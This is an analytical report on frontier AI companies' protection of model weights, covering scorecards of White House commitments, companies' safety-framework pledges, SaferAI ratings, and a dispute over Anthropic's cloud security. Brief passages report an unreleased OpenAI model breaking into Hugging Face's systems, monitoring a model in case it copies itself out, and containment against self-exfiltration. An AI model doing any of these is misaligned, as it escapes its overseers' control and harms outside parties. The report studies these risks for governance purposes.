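The eight commitments cover subjects as different as testing for dangerous capabilities, labelling AI-generated images and using AI against climate change. One is to protect "proprietary and unreleased" weights, which excludes any that a company has released publicly.

The White House did not specify how much a company had to do to keep a promise, so Wang and colleagues turned phrases from the commitments into 30 yes-or-no items, each worth one point. Three of the items are about model weights.

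| Item | The promise | What a company had to publish | What did not count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secure environment | "storing and working with the weights in an appropriately secure environment" | Evidence of security controls that protect the weights themselves | General good practice in cybersecurity or cloud security |
| Insider threats | "establishing a robust insider threat detection program" | Evidence of such a programme for its models or AI services | A stated intention to set one up |
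| Access | "limiting access to model weights to those whose job function requires it" | Evidence that only authorised staff who need the weights can reach them | Limits on access to data or code |

The rule against giving credit for general good practice puts a company like Google at a disadvantage. Dan H cited hardware login keys as an example of Google's good security, but they would get no credit here because they protect the whole company rather than the weights in particular.

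None of the items measures how strong the protection is. A company that could stop only a lone professional hacker could earn all three points with much the same few paragraphs as one that could stop a foreign intelligence agency. The method is modelled on the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scores AI developers on openness, and the scores here are also closer to a measure of openness than of security.

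### How the researchers scored

The researchers collected blog posts, technical reports, safety frameworks and other documents from each company, then used Perplexity, an AI search service, to look for more. They excluded leaks, press reports and outside analysis, so each company's score depended on what it chose to publish. They counted only what they had gathered by 31 December 2024.

The study scored 16 companies on 30 items each, giving 480 scores. Two of the four authors independently scored each item for each company and gave a source and a quotation to justify the score. They agreed on 363 of the 480, or 75.6 per cent, and all four authors discussed the other 117 to reach a decision. Wang and colleagues call this substantial agreement, but two people who each awarded points by tossing a coin would agree about half the time. The researchers attribute many of the disagreements to the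 vague wording of the commitments. They also refined the detailed criteria during scoring, as disagreements came up.

These disagreements matter more for weight security than for the overall score. Weight security has only three items, so one changed judgement moves a company's score on it by 33 percentage points, compared with about 3 for its overall score.

### The results

The companies averaged about 53 per cent across all the items, though different versions of the paper give figures from 52 to 54. They averaged 17 per cent on securing model weights, the lowest figure for any commitment, and 11 of the 16 companies scored zero on it. The next lowest average was 34 per cent, for rewarding outsiders who report flaws.

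| Company | All 30 items | Weight security | Secure environment | Insider threats | Access |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 83.3% | 67% | Yes | No | Yes |
| Anthropic | 80.0% | 67% | Yes | Yes | No |
| Google | 76.7% | 33% | No | No | Yes |
| Microsoft | 73.3% | 67% | Yes | No | Yes |
| Amazon | 66.7% | 33% | Yes | No | No |
| Meta | 66.7% | 0% | No | No | No |

One passage in the longer version of the paper gives Anthropic and Microsoft the same overall score as OpenAI, 83.3 per cent, but the scores for the individual items add up to the figures in the table instead.

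OpenAI earned its two points on weights by describing secure research environments and a service called AccessManager, which controls who inside the company can reach sensitive resources, including weights. Microsoft described security controls specific to its models and said it logs requests for access to its AI technology. Only Anthropic disclosed an insider-risk programme, which was part of its published security standard.

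Anthropic did not get the point for limiting access. It would be odd for a company to look for disloyal employees while letting anyone on the staff open the weights, so Anthropic probably does limit access, and either it did not publish this or the researchers did not find it.

OpenAI scored 25 points and Anthropic 24. OpenAI leads because of the commitment to address society's greatest challenges, which is unrelated to protecting model weights. OpenAI earned two points on it, for its work with a cancer-care company and for a free AI course for teachers, while Anthropic earned none. Without that commitment, Anthropic would lead 24 to 23.

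The average of 17 per cent for weight security is low partly because of which companies signed. The six companies in the table were the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for the safe development of advanced AI. Together they earned 8 of the 18 points available to them, or 44 per cent. The other ten signers earned none of their 30. Some of those ten hardly develop models, and Wang and colleagues think it made little sense to ask such companies for more security around model weights.

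The researchers decided that Palantir was not a frontier developer and gave it all three points by default in its detailed entry, but their headline figures count its score as zero. If Palantir keeps its three points, the total rises from 8 to 11 out of 48, the average rises from 17 to 23 per cent, and the number of companies scoring zero falls from 11 to ten. Wang and colleagues give both averages in the version they published at a conference on AI ethics.

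The researchers were more consistent in scoring the promise to label AI-generated audio and images. A company passed by default if its main models produced neither, which helped raise the average for that commitment to 92 per cent. Part of the gap between the best and worst results therefore comes from how the researchers handled promises that didn't apply.

### What a zero means

A zero on an item means the researchers found no company document that met the criterion. For Scale AI and Stability AI, they found nothing relevant on model weights. Other companies had published material that was too general. Nvidia, for example, sells security services to its clients but did not clearly disclose that it uses them when training its own models. Inflection described limits on access to its data and code but did not specifically mention weights.

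Meta had said it intended to detect insider threats but gave no evidence that it was doing so. The researchers scored each company on its flagship model, which for Meta was Llama 3.3, a model with public weights. Meta's promise still covered its unreleased models, but its score of zero is weak evidence about how it protected them.

OpenAI's score of zero for insider threats may also understate what the company was doing. The entry reads "No evidence found", yet it cites a 2024 article with the headline "OpenAI is Hiring Someone to Investigate its Own Employees". The researchers had ruled out press reports as evidence, and a job advertisement does not show that a working programme existed.

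Only one of the eight commitments, on public reporting, requires disclosure, so a company could have fully kept its promise to protect its model weights and still scored zero on it. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this and add that some companies may have withheld information for security reasons or lacked the authority to disclose what they had shared with governments.

A point also shows only that a company has described a protection. The researchers could check that the description existed, but they could not test whether the protection worked, so OpenAI would have received the same point even if its AccessManager had a serious flaw.

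The study's security rankings differ greatly from AI Lab Watch's because the study gives points for describing current controls rather than for preparing for SL5. OpenAI and Microsoft scored zero for security on AI Lab Watch but tie with Anthropic for first place in this study, with Google behind all three.

### The case for verifiable disclosure

Wang and colleagues recommend that companies disclose how they keep their public commitments, in a form that outsiders can verify. They suggest, for example, that each company publish a report six months after signing that lists what it did for each commitment. The report should also show whether the company changed anything, since it may have promised only what it was already doing. They also want future commitments to specify what evidence would be enough to show that a company kept them, and to set different duties for companies that do different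 things.

The obvious objection to disclosure is that it can help a thief. The researchers accept that complete openness could weaken the protection, but they point out that at least one company had met each of the three items on weights. If Anthropic can disclose that it has an insider-risk programme, other companies probably can too. This argument is convincing for the basic facts that the rubric requires, because a thief learns little from hearing that a large AI company watches for disloyal staff. It is less convincing for the details that would show whether a programme works, such as which behaviour sets off an alarm. An outside auditor could examine those details in private, but the recommendation does not specify who would do the checking.

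Several companies had already published accounts of how they were keeping their promises, and the researchers were often unimpressed. For example, they cite the statement "we're prioritizing cybersecurity safeguards to protect proprietary and unreleased models", which came with no proof. They preferred a web page where Anthropic lists its commitments beside the actions it has taken, though they note that the page does not establish that Anthropic has met its commitments.

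In *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House*, Transformer reports that several people described voluntary commitments as a good first step because they were faster and more flexible than legislation. That may justify letting companies choose their own security measures, but it is a poor reason for letting them keep quiet about whether they have chosen any. Some laws now require disclosure.

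In 2024 a journalist at *MIT Technology Review* asked the seven original signers what they had done about each commitment, and all except Inflection replied. According to Wang and colleagues, the article found evidence of work on testing, labelling and safety research but less evidence of information sharing and public reporting, which largely agrees with their own results.

The researchers revised their paper in September 2025 but kept the cut-off at the end of 2024. Their scores therefore leave out later disclosures, including Anthropic's announcement in May 2025 that it had met a stricter standard of its own for protecting weights.

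## Security pledges in companies' safety frameworks and SaferAI's ratings of them

The security standard that Anthropic said it had met in May 2025 comes from its safety framework. In most such frameworks, companies promise to protect a model's weights more strongly once the model reaches a certain threshold, such as being able to help a novice make a biological weapon. These promises are the closest each company comes to saying publicly which thieves it intends to keep out.

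In May 2024, sixteen companies agreed at a summit in Seoul to publish a safety framework. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, reported in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) that twelve companies had one by December 2025. Eleven of the twelve frameworks, including those of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, covered the security of model weights. These five companies differ a good deal in how much security they promise.

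### Google DeepMind's recommended levels

Google DeepMind recommends a security level, based on RAND's scale, for models that reach its main thresholds. In 2025 the recommended levels ranged from about SL2 to about SL4. It recommended SL4 for models that could do AI research with almost no human involvement and SL3 for slightly less capable models.

Google published the current version of its framework in April 2026. It raised the security level for models that people could misuse, for example to build weapons or attack computer systems, to a new "Security Level 2+". According to *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, this level adds measures against insiders and against well-resourced attackers who don't work for a state. RAND puts insiders and crime syndicates in its third class of attackers, so 2+ seems to fall between SL2 and SL3.

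Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) does not commit Google to reaching the security level it recommends for a model. Google can judge a lower level adequate, for example because it matches or exceeds the security of other models with similar capabilities. If Google recommended SL3 for a model while its competitors kept similar models at SL2, it could judge SL2 adequate without breaking its own rules. It could also decide that the benefits of publishing the weights outweigh the risks.

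Google's security condition covers further development of a model as well as its external release, whereas Google needs its safeguards against misuse only before external release. This makes sense because a thief can steal a model long before customers can use it.

Google DeepMind (2025) described the recommended levels as the minimum for the whole field and said that some of its own practices might exceed them. That is plausible, given Google's long experience of protecting valuable data. But Google has not committed to anything above the minimum, so readers can't tell from the framework how far its practices exceed it.

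### Anthropic's ASL-3 Security Standard

Anthropic is more specific about attackers. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) required the AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) Security Standard for models that could significantly help people with basic technical training make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The standard should leave Anthropic "highly protected" against most attempts to steal the models' weights, and the policy lists which attackers this covers.

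| Attackers the standard covers | Attackers it leaves out |
|---|---|
| Politically motivated hackers, criminal groups and terrorists | State programmes that specifically target Anthropic |
| Corporate spies | About ten other groups with state-level resources that can build new attacks from unknown software flaws |
| State programmes that use broad, untargeted techniques | Employees under the control of a state |
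| Employees with no access to systems that process the weights | Employees who have such access or can request it |

To meet the standard, Anthropic has to identify likely routes of attack, control and monitor access to the weights, vet the software and hardware it relies on, and have independent experts test its defences. It expected roughly 5 to 10 per cent of its employees to work on security and related tasks.

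Anthropic's (2026) page on the policy's history still lists the controls the company was planning in October 2024. Staff would get only temporary access to weights, and would need a hardware login device, a stated reason and approval. Anthropic would also plant fake weights to expose intruders. It said many of these measures were already in place but did not specify which. This may be why Wang and colleagues, whose evidence ended in December 2024, gave Anthropic no point for limiting access.

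ASL-3 falls between RAND's SL2 and SL3 in the attackers it covers, though it is easy to confuse with SL3. Unlike ASL-3, SL3 is meant to stop a disgruntled employee with sensitive access.

Anthropic added the exception for employees with access on 14 May 2025, the same month that it put the standard into effect for its new model Claude Opus 4. Until then, it had explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". The standard still covers only employees without access, who would find it hardest to steal the weights.

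Anthropic gives its reasons in the changelog of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). ASL-3 addresses the danger that large numbers of people could use a model without safeguards. Anthropic thinks this is more likely to happen through a jailbreak, a way of phrasing requests that gets round the safeguards, than through theft of the model's weights. It adds that so few employees could steal the weights that they don't change the risk much. But a single employee who put the weights online would give everyone a copy without safeguards, so the number of potential thieves matters less than how likely any of them is to publish what they take.

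Stein-Perlman called the exception dubious and presumed that Anthropic had added it at the last minute because it could not meet the old version in time. The timing fits, but he offered no direct evidence. His stronger objection is that many outsiders can hack an employee's account or computer, so a company that is vulnerable to its own staff is also vulnerable to those outsiders. A criminal gang that takes over a researcher's account is still within ASL-3's scope, but controls that could not stop the researcher may not stop the gang either. The exception therefore also weakens the promise about criminals, although the wording of that promise did not change.

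### Anthropic's rewrite of February 2026

Under the 2025 policy, once a model could dramatically speed up AI progress, Anthropic would need to meet at least a higher standard, ASL-4, which should stop even states from stealing the weights. Anthropic had not yet written that standard. But *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by GovAI, a research centre on AI governance, points out that the company had committed to pausing development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level.

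Anthropic replaced the policy on 24 February 2026. The new policy separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it recommends for the whole industry. Protection against theft by states is among the recommendations, which Anthropic says it "cannot commit to following" on its own. Version 3.4, which took effect in July 2026, keeps this division. The table compares the two policies on the security of model weights, though their thresholds are not exactly the same, especially in the second row.

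| What the model can do | Required in May 2025 | Anthropic's own plan, July 2026 | Recommended for the industry, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Help people with basic training make known types of chemical or biological weapon | ASL-3 | Keep or improve ASL-3 protections | Precautions against opportunistic theft |
| Help well-resourced teams make new types of weapon | ASL-4 expected | Protections at least as strong as ASL-3 | Roughly SL4 |
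| Automate or dramatically speed up AI research | At least ASL-4 | Research projects on extreme security; close monitoring of all critical AI development | Roughly SL4 |

Anthropic argues in the introduction to the new policy that overall risk depends on every developer, and that if careful companies stopped to build stronger defences while others carried on, the least careful would set the pace. In announcing the change, Anthropic (2026) added that the strongest safeguards might be impossible without collective action, that its tests often could not establish whether a model had passed a threshold, and that governments had been slow to act. Anthropic could have defined ASL-4 to be easy to meet, but thought this would go against the spirit of the policy.

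To illustrate how hard the higher levels are to reach, Anthropic quoted RAND's 2024 statement that SL5 was "currently not possible". The quotation only partly supports the decision, because Anthropic recommends roughly SL4 for its most dangerous models. SL5 was relevant, since Anthropic had warned in 2025 that the third row might need more than ASL-4, but the quotation does not show that a company acting alone is unable to protect itself against the ordinary operations of a capable state.

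The earlier promise also had an exception, which let Anthropic lower its required safeguards if a competitor passed, or was about to pass, a dangerous threshold without comparable measures. Anthropic would then have to acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to act. The new policy binds Anthropic to aim for something similar to state-level protection only in special circumstances, whereas the old one required that protection unless the exception applied.

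There are two such circumstances, both involving models that could automate AI research. If Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will delay its own work until it can make a strong argument that the catastrophic risk is contained. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, it will match or exceed their protection, again delaying its work if necessary. Under a third, weaker commitment, if a competitor adopts a significantly better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost, Anthropic will make a significant effort to match it but won't necessarily delay its work.

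The first two commitments may rarely apply. Several companies are usually close to the frontier, and they keep their security details secret, so Anthropic would struggle to find strong evidence about all of them. It acknowledges that it will often lack the information to tell whether these situations have arisen. It also says it would strongly consider pausing in other cases, but it does not commit to doing so.

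Anthropic now publishes separate security goals, which it describes as public targets rather than hard commitments. In its Frontier Safety Roadmap, Anthropic (2026) aims to complete a "strong majority" of a list of security improvements by July 2027. It also says there that its systems could plausibly automate the work of large research teams "as soon as early 2027". Its systems could therefore reach the threshold for which it recommends SL4 months before its main security goal is due.

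The archive of Anthropic's *Previous goals* (2026) includes one such target, a small-scale trial of how its staff would work under extreme security, including on networks cut off from the outside world. In May 2026 Anthropic moved the deadline for the first phase from May to September to put more effort into the list of improvements. It also doubted that isolated networks would be feasible within one or two years. By October it had built prototypes and was planning to run some models in isolated environments "in the near future", though it had not concentrated on the physical security such a system would need. So Anthropic is working on stronger protection even without the old requirement, but it can change the deadline or the priority at any time.

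The writer Zvi Mowshowitz was harsher about the new policy as a whole, concluding in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that it left Anthropic with "almost no meaningful commitments" about releasing models, since the company promises to make a good argument but decides for itself what counts as one. Anthropic does provide for outside reviewers in some cases, and it must explain in regular public reports where it falls short of its recommendations. These provisions make it harder to relax security quietly, but they don't set a security minimum above ASL-3.

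### OpenAI, Meta and xAI

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two thresholds, High and Critical, for abilities in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and improving AI itself. OpenAI promises appropriate security controls while it develops a model that reaches High. A model that reaches Critical needs strong safeguards during development even if OpenAI doesn't plan to release it.

OpenAI's security standard for High models consists of general principles and doesn't specify which attackers it should stop. In *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, Stein-Perlman approved of the principles' direction but thought it "impossible to evaluate security level based on principles like these". He later guessed that they amounted to SL2 or slightly better. One principle is that OpenAI should publish summaries of its security findings, including those from independent audits. That would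 help outsiders a great deal, but Stein-Perlman pointed out that OpenAI had ignored similar commitments before.

The 2025 framework left the security standard for Critical models to be written later. Stein-Perlman thought the Critical thresholds for cybersecurity and AI research sounded very high, which would have given OpenAI plenty of time to write the standard. But OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* (2026) on 1 September that its model Astra had reached the cybersecurity threshold. With the right tools, Astra can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them, without a person guiding each step.

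OpenAI had by then begun to monitor Astra's reasoning and actions, including during training, and to interrupt risky ones. This could help if the model tried to copy itself, but it would do much less to stop an outsider from stealing it. In August OpenAI was rewriting the whole framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), partly because another of its unreleased models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

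Like Anthropic's old policy, OpenAI's 2025 framework allows it to relax its safeguards if a competitor releases a dangerous model without similar protection. But OpenAI set stricter conditions. It must rigorously confirm what the competitor has done, judge that relaxing would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, announce the change, and stay more protective than the competitor. Google's clause on matching other models does not require it to protect its models better than competitors do. If OpenAI keeps to its conditions, one careless competitor could lead it to weaken its security, but not to the competitor's level. Secrecy is again a problem, since a company can hardly prove that its security is better than a competitor's when neither discloses the details.

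Meta's thresholds depend on whether a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe, so an ability that people could easily get elsewhere may not count. Meta promises to stop developing a model that reaches its critical threshold if it cannot reduce the risk. xAI said its framework covers the thresholds and procedures that it "may utilize", which commits it to little. In August 2025, xAI claimed that it could stop a motivated thief who lacked state backing. Stein-Perlman did not believe this, but the claim specified a type of attacker, which OpenAI's principles do not.

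### Whether the plans aim high enough

In 2025, Stein-Perlman mainly criticized the companies for planning to reach only SL3 or SL4 even for very powerful models, when he thought SL5 would be necessary. He also doubted that they would reach even those levels. He thought Google's framework lacked details that would make its plans credible and gave outsiders no way to hold the company to them. He thought Anthropic's undefined ASL-4 standard amounted to little more than "trust us". Amodei predicted that AI would probably be smarter than Nobel Prize winners in most fields of science by 2027, but Stein-Perlman saw no sign that Anthropic would be able to protect its models from states by then.

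He added that a company with a plan may not carry it out. It may discover that a model has passed a threshold before it has built the defences its framework calls for. He expected companies to abandon expensive plans, and he was largely right about Anthropic, which dropped its commitment to state-level protection within a year.

He wanted each company to state what level of security would be appropriate if it had no competitors, and to admit openly when it fell short. Anthropic's rewrite does much of this by presenting its plans alongside its recommendations. He and Anthropic still disagree about the level. Anthropic recommends roughly SL4, and it would not require companies under a credible system of shared safety rules to guard against theft by one another.

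SL4 is meant to stop standard operations by the leading cyber powers, and SL5 is meant to stop their top-priority operations. A model that could automate AI research would probably be a top priority for a rival state, which supports Stein-Perlman's view. But some of RAND's experts doubted that any system could seriously hinder a top-priority operation.

### How SaferAI rates the frameworks

In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), Stelling, Murray and colleagues at SaferAI rated the twelve published frameworks on 65 criteria based on risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Mistral and Z.ai had promised a framework but not published one, and DeepSeek and Alibaba had done neither, so these four have no rating. The Future of Life Institute also uses SaferAI's criteria in its Index.

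The criteria fall into four groups, called dimensions, with equal weight:

- **Risk identification:** how the company finds and models possible dangers.
- **Risk analysis and evaluation:** how much risk it will accept, and which measurements would show that it has reached the limit.
- **Risk treatment:** which safeguards it will use, and how it will check that they work.
- **Risk governance:** who makes the decisions, and who checks them.

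A company gets 0 per cent on a criterion that its framework doesn't mention, 10 for a bare acknowledgement, 25 for a partial answer, 50 for a moderate one, 75 for a good one, 90 for an excellent one and 100 for an exemplary one. Firm promises score higher than phrases such as "we may consider". One researcher scored the first three dimensions and another scored governance. Two more then reviewed all 780 scores for consistency. Unlike Wang and colleagues, the researchers looked only at the frameworks, not at the companies' other publications.

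| Company | Overall | Identification | Analysis | Treatment | Governance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 26% | 21% | 41% | 49% |
| OpenAI | 33% | 32% | 28% | 38% | 35% |
| Meta | 21% | 23% | 27% | 20% | 15% |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 22% | 21% | 27% | 11% |
| xAI | 16% | 22% | 21% | 5% | 16% |
| Median of all twelve | 18% | 16% | 17% | 21% | 20% |

The Canadian company Cohere had the lowest overall score, 8 per cent. G42, from the United Arab Emirates, came third with 24 per cent, but SaferAI had helped to write its framework, as the researchers disclose. A company that copied its competitors' best answer to each criterion would score 51 per cent. The low scores therefore reflect demanding criteria as well as weak frameworks, though companies could do much better by adopting what others already promise.

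SaferAI rates weight security under risk treatment, one of its four dimensions, in a set of criteria called containment. These cover the controls that stop people from stealing a model and stop a model from copying itself out of the company's systems. Risk treatment also covers safeguards against misuse by customers, evidence that a model is safe, and monitoring after release, so a company could do fairly well on it by describing its chatbot's filters in detail while promising little about its weights. Because containment is only part of risk treatment, it makes up less than a quarter of the overall score.

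The treatment scores are still more relevant to security than the overall scores. Anthropic and OpenAI lead on both. Google DeepMind scores seven points higher than Meta on treatment but one point lower overall. xAI has the lowest treatment score of the twelve companies, at 5 per cent, but its overall score is close to the median. Anyone who used the overall scores to compare security would underrate Google DeepMind relative to Meta and miss most of xAI's weakness.

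Small changes in scoring could also close the one-point gaps between neighbouring companies. With 65 criteria, the average criterion accounts for about 1.5 per cent of the overall score. Raising a company from 25 to 50 per cent on one criterion would add roughly 0.4 points, so about three slightly more generous judgements could put OpenAI level with Anthropic or Google level with Meta. The 18-point gap between Anthropic and xAI is much less sensitive to such changes.

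The ratings also predate some of the changes described above. Anthropic's 34 per cent is for its May 2025 policy, which included the ASL-4 requirement, not for the 2026 rewrite. Google also moved to Security Level 2+ after the ratings. Neither change would necessarily move the company's score in the expected direction. Anthropic's rewrite, for example, dropped a firm security requirement but added detailed rules on public reports and outside review, which fall under governance.

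### Good wording and good protection

Stelling and colleagues assessed what companies commit to in their frameworks, and they warn that a company with strong practices and little documentation could score below one with weaker practices and clearer promises. AI Lab Watch, which counted safety research and other public evidence, gave Google DeepMind about 20 per cent and Meta 5. SaferAI rated Meta slightly above Google because Meta's framework had more explicit commitments on modelling risks and on monitoring models after release, while Google relied more on phrases such as "may be updated if deemed necessary".

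The same thing could happen with weight security. Suppose Company A writes in its framework, "Two people will approve every request for access to the weights, and we will review the list of approvers every three months." Company B writes, "We may strengthen access controls as appropriate." On a criterion about access to weights, A might get 75 per cent and B 10. If A's approvers accept every request without reading it, while B keeps its weights on isolated servers and pays experts to attack them every month, B's weights would be much harder to steal. The scores would still be correct, because they measure what each company has promised.

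SaferAI has a reasonable defence of this approach. Its criteria cover practices that the researchers believe companies should document publicly, because a framework is supposed to let outsiders hold a company to account. Nobody can hold company B to a promise it never made, and its managers could drop the isolated servers next year without telling anyone. A high score is therefore useful even if it does not measure protection, provided companies keep their promises.

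Companies do not always follow their frameworks. xAI's framework committed it to sharing the results of its safety tests, but it released Grok 4 without the document in which companies usually report them. The draft framework also set specific limits on dangerous abilities, which xAI removed from the final version in August 2025. Grok 4 scored above the draft limits in tests of hacking ability.

California now allows fines of up to $1 million for each violation of a company's own framework, although what counts as a violation is unclear. The fines could make companies more likely to keep their promises, which would make SaferAI's ratings a better guide to what companies do. They could also encourage companies to promise less, since a sentence like company B's would be almost impossible to violate.

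## What public information can show about weight security

The scorecards all depend mainly on what companies choose to publish. The Future of Life Institute says its Index cannot assess what companies spend on protecting weights, because they rarely disclose it. AI Lab Watch, SaferAI and the White House study give scores that cover weight security, but the scorers could not inspect the companies' systems either. A low score may therefore mean that a company has bad security, or that it has good security but has published little about it.

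### Why companies publish so little

Some of the secrecy is justified, because details can help a thief. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) accept in *Frontier AI Auditing* that many security details are legitimately confidential, and note that outsiders often need expert help to interpret them. They think companies may publish even less in future, because criminals and states could use the details to get round safeguards.

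A company also loses very little by staying silent. Brundage points out in *Why I'm Not a Security Doomer* that hackers might break into a company without the public ever finding out. Users and national security could then suffer while the company loses no money or reputation.

Good security, by contrast, has immediate drawbacks, mostly lost speed. Restricting access to the weights makes it harder for some employees to contribute, and restricting who may know how the models work leaves fewer people thinking about each research problem. Brundage judged that no leading company was more than a few months ahead of its closest competitor, so none could accept a measure that, say, halved the speed of its research. He thought companies were gradually tightening security as far as they believed they could. Customers can't see how far each company has gone, so a company that does less may release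 products sooner without losing any trust.

### How a secure company can score badly

Alder, an invented company, lets its staff use its model weights only through a restricted interface, requires two people to approve every sensitive step, and hires experts who regularly try to break in. Its managers publish nothing about this because they don't want to help thieves. Birch, also invented, publishes three short, true paragraphs, one for each item on model weights in the White House study. In them, Birch reports that it keeps its weights in an environment with its own security controls, has a programme to detect disloyal staff, and limits access to people whose jobs require it. But the controls are out of date, the programme consists of one part-time employee, and Birch has decided that 400 of its 500 employees need access.

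| | Alder | Birch |
|---|---|---|
| Strongest attackers it could probably stop | Criminal syndicates (SL3) | Amateurs (SL1) |
| What it publishes about its weights | Nothing | Three paragraphs |
| Points for weight security | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 |

A high score is good evidence of security if secure companies publish much more often than insecure ones. Suppose that half of all companies are secure, and that 60 per cent of the secure ones and 30 per cent of the others publish a description of their protections. A company that publishes then has about a 67 per cent chance of being secure, compared with about 36 per cent for one that doesn't. If both groups publish equally often, publishing is not evidence either way. If secure companies are more secretive and the two percentages are reversed, a company that publishes has only about a 33 per cent chance of being secure. Nobody outside the companies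 knows which of these patterns is closest to the truth.

A company's silence suggests weak security only where buyers can check what sellers tell them, because secure companies can then distinguish themselves by speaking up. In AI, as Brundage and colleagues point out, less careful companies can make similar claims more cheaply because they don't have to pay for the protections. Alder would gain little by publishing its own three paragraphs, since they would look much like Birch's.

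### Why a company cannot simply prove its security

Alder's managers might want to prove that the company is at SL3, but according to AI Lab Watch, a company can't simply choose to demonstrate its security level. This makes cooperation harder, because even if all companies have made the same promise, each can reasonably suspect that its competitors aren't fully keeping it.

Proving that weights are secure is difficult because the company has to show that no route to them works. Testers can prove there is a weakness by breaking in, but if they fail, they have shown only that they did not find a way in with the time and money they had. Ten testers working for a month have fewer resources than the criminal syndicates in RAND's third class of attackers, and their failure is almost no evidence that the weights are safe from a state with 1,000 specialists and several years. The testers would also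 need to know about every copy of the weights, since a thief can take the least guarded one. Even a thorough test goes out of date as the company changes its systems, and Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit's conclusions can become misleading within days or weeks.

They propose that independent auditors examine confidential information and publish only their conclusions, as financial auditors do. The audits would cover four areas of risk, including information security, which covers the theft of weights. They propose four levels of assurance. At the first, which they consider the best of current practice, auditors rely heavily on what the company gives them. At the second, auditors see more confidential information and look at the company as a whole. The third and fourth, which would eventually let auditors rule out serious deception by the company, are not yet feasible.

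According to the paper, auditing of this kind did not yet exist in December 2025. Most outside testers had only the access that ordinary customers have, and they mainly studied what models can do rather than how companies operate. Auditing can also fail when auditors earn most of their income from a few large clients. The paper cites Enron and Wirecard, whose auditors missed enormous frauds, as examples. Only a handful of companies build frontier AI, so their auditors could easily become just as dependent on a few clients.

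Without such audits, companies and outside assessors can disagree indefinitely. Anthropic objected to RAND's assessment because RAND had not seen Anthropic's internal systems. The objection is fair, but it applies equally to every favourable rating from outside.

### The dispute over Anthropic's cloud providers

In November 2025 Habryka, in *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments*, tried to check one company's claim from outside. RSP stands for Responsible Scaling Policy. He published his argument on LessWrong, an online forum where many people discuss AI risk, having sent Anthropic roughly the same text a month or two earlier. It goes like this:

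1. Anthropic promised that its ASL-3 Security Standard would protect its weights from corporate spies, among other attackers.
2. Copies of the weights are in many data centres that belong to Amazon and Google, and Microsoft had just announced that it would offer Anthropic's models too.
3. If a senior executive at one of these companies approved a theft, the company's own spies would have almost unlimited physical access to the machines.
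4. A competent team with that access could extract the weights.
5. Anthropic therefore lacks a protection that it promised.

He inferred the second step from the many regions where the cloud companies sell access to Claude. For the fourth, he cited an Anthropic paper on the measures data centres would need to resist people with physical access. Most of those measures were not standard practice.

Habryka did not think such a theft was likely. He guessed there was about a 50 per cent chance that at least one of the three companies had a team capable of it, and about a 6 per cent chance that any of them would consider an attempt worth the risk within a year. But Anthropic had promised to be protected against corporate spies in general, including those with little reason to try. He didn't consider Anthropic's choice reckless, and mainly wanted to know whether the policy meant anything.

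Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, replied that the company applied its ASL-3 protections in every environment, including the cloud, and had made no exceptions. He said he could not discuss specific partners. Habryka then asked whether this meant that none of the cloud companies could extract the weights, even with a senior executive's support. According to Habryka, Clinton answered briefly that the exception for insiders, which Anthropic had added in May 2025, addressed this concern. He also made some comments off the record.

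Holden Karnofsky, who also works at Anthropic, agreed that the policy did not cover the scenario. The exception covers insiders who have, or can request, access to "systems that process model weights". Karnofsky thought "insider" could include people at partner companies, and he cited a definition from the US government's cybersecurity agency. He also doubted that cloud companies had teams whose job was to steal from their partners. Habryka answered that everyone he had asked took "insiders" to mean Anthropic's own staff. He argued that, on Karnofsky's reading, Anthropic could send its weights to the head of a competing company, and a theft by that person would not break the policy. He estimated that the exception would then cover 2,000 to 3,000 people, while he and others had assumed 50 to 100.

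Both men made concessions. Karnofsky explained that he had meant only people with authorised access to the weights themselves. He didn't know why the policy referred to the systems instead, and he said he would argue for clearer wording in the next version. This concession was important because it put most data-centre staff back among the attackers Anthropic had promised to stop. Karnofsky's impression was that Anthropic was well protected against them, but he said the judgement was not his to make and he did not know all the details of how the company had vetted its partners' controls.

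Habryka accepted that Anthropic's reading was "not wholly inconsistent" with the policy, but he was about 75 per cent confident that a neutral judge would prefer his own. He also thought it could be reasonable for Anthropic not to defend against large American competitors, provided it said so clearly.

After Karnofsky's concession, the main question was whether people with physical access to the machines could get the weights out. A reader argued that well-run cloud companies prevent this. He cited Amazon's Nitro System, which Amazon designed to keep all its staff from reaching customers' data, and said the security firm NCC Group had found no gaps in it. Habryka replied that attackers with unlimited access to hardware have a long record of getting past such protections, and that Anthropic's own paper implied that data centres were not yet secure enough.

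Public information is not enough to tell whether Anthropic kept its promise. NCC Group examined one company's system, so its findings are not direct evidence about Google or Microsoft. Anthropic's paper describes what data centres should do, and Habryka had to guess how much of it Anthropic's providers had already done. An outsider would need to see the contracts, the machines and the access records to find out.

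Habryka could make his accusation only because Anthropic had listed the attackers it meant to stop. Nobody could make a similar case against OpenAI, whose standard for its High models names no attackers. Karnofsky concluded from the exchange that including so much specific detail in a policy was unlikely to be a good idea. His reaction is understandable, but if other companies reach the same conclusion, outsiders will have even less to check. The question still applies under Anthropic's new policy, which keeps the ASL-3 protections.

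### Reported breaches as evidence

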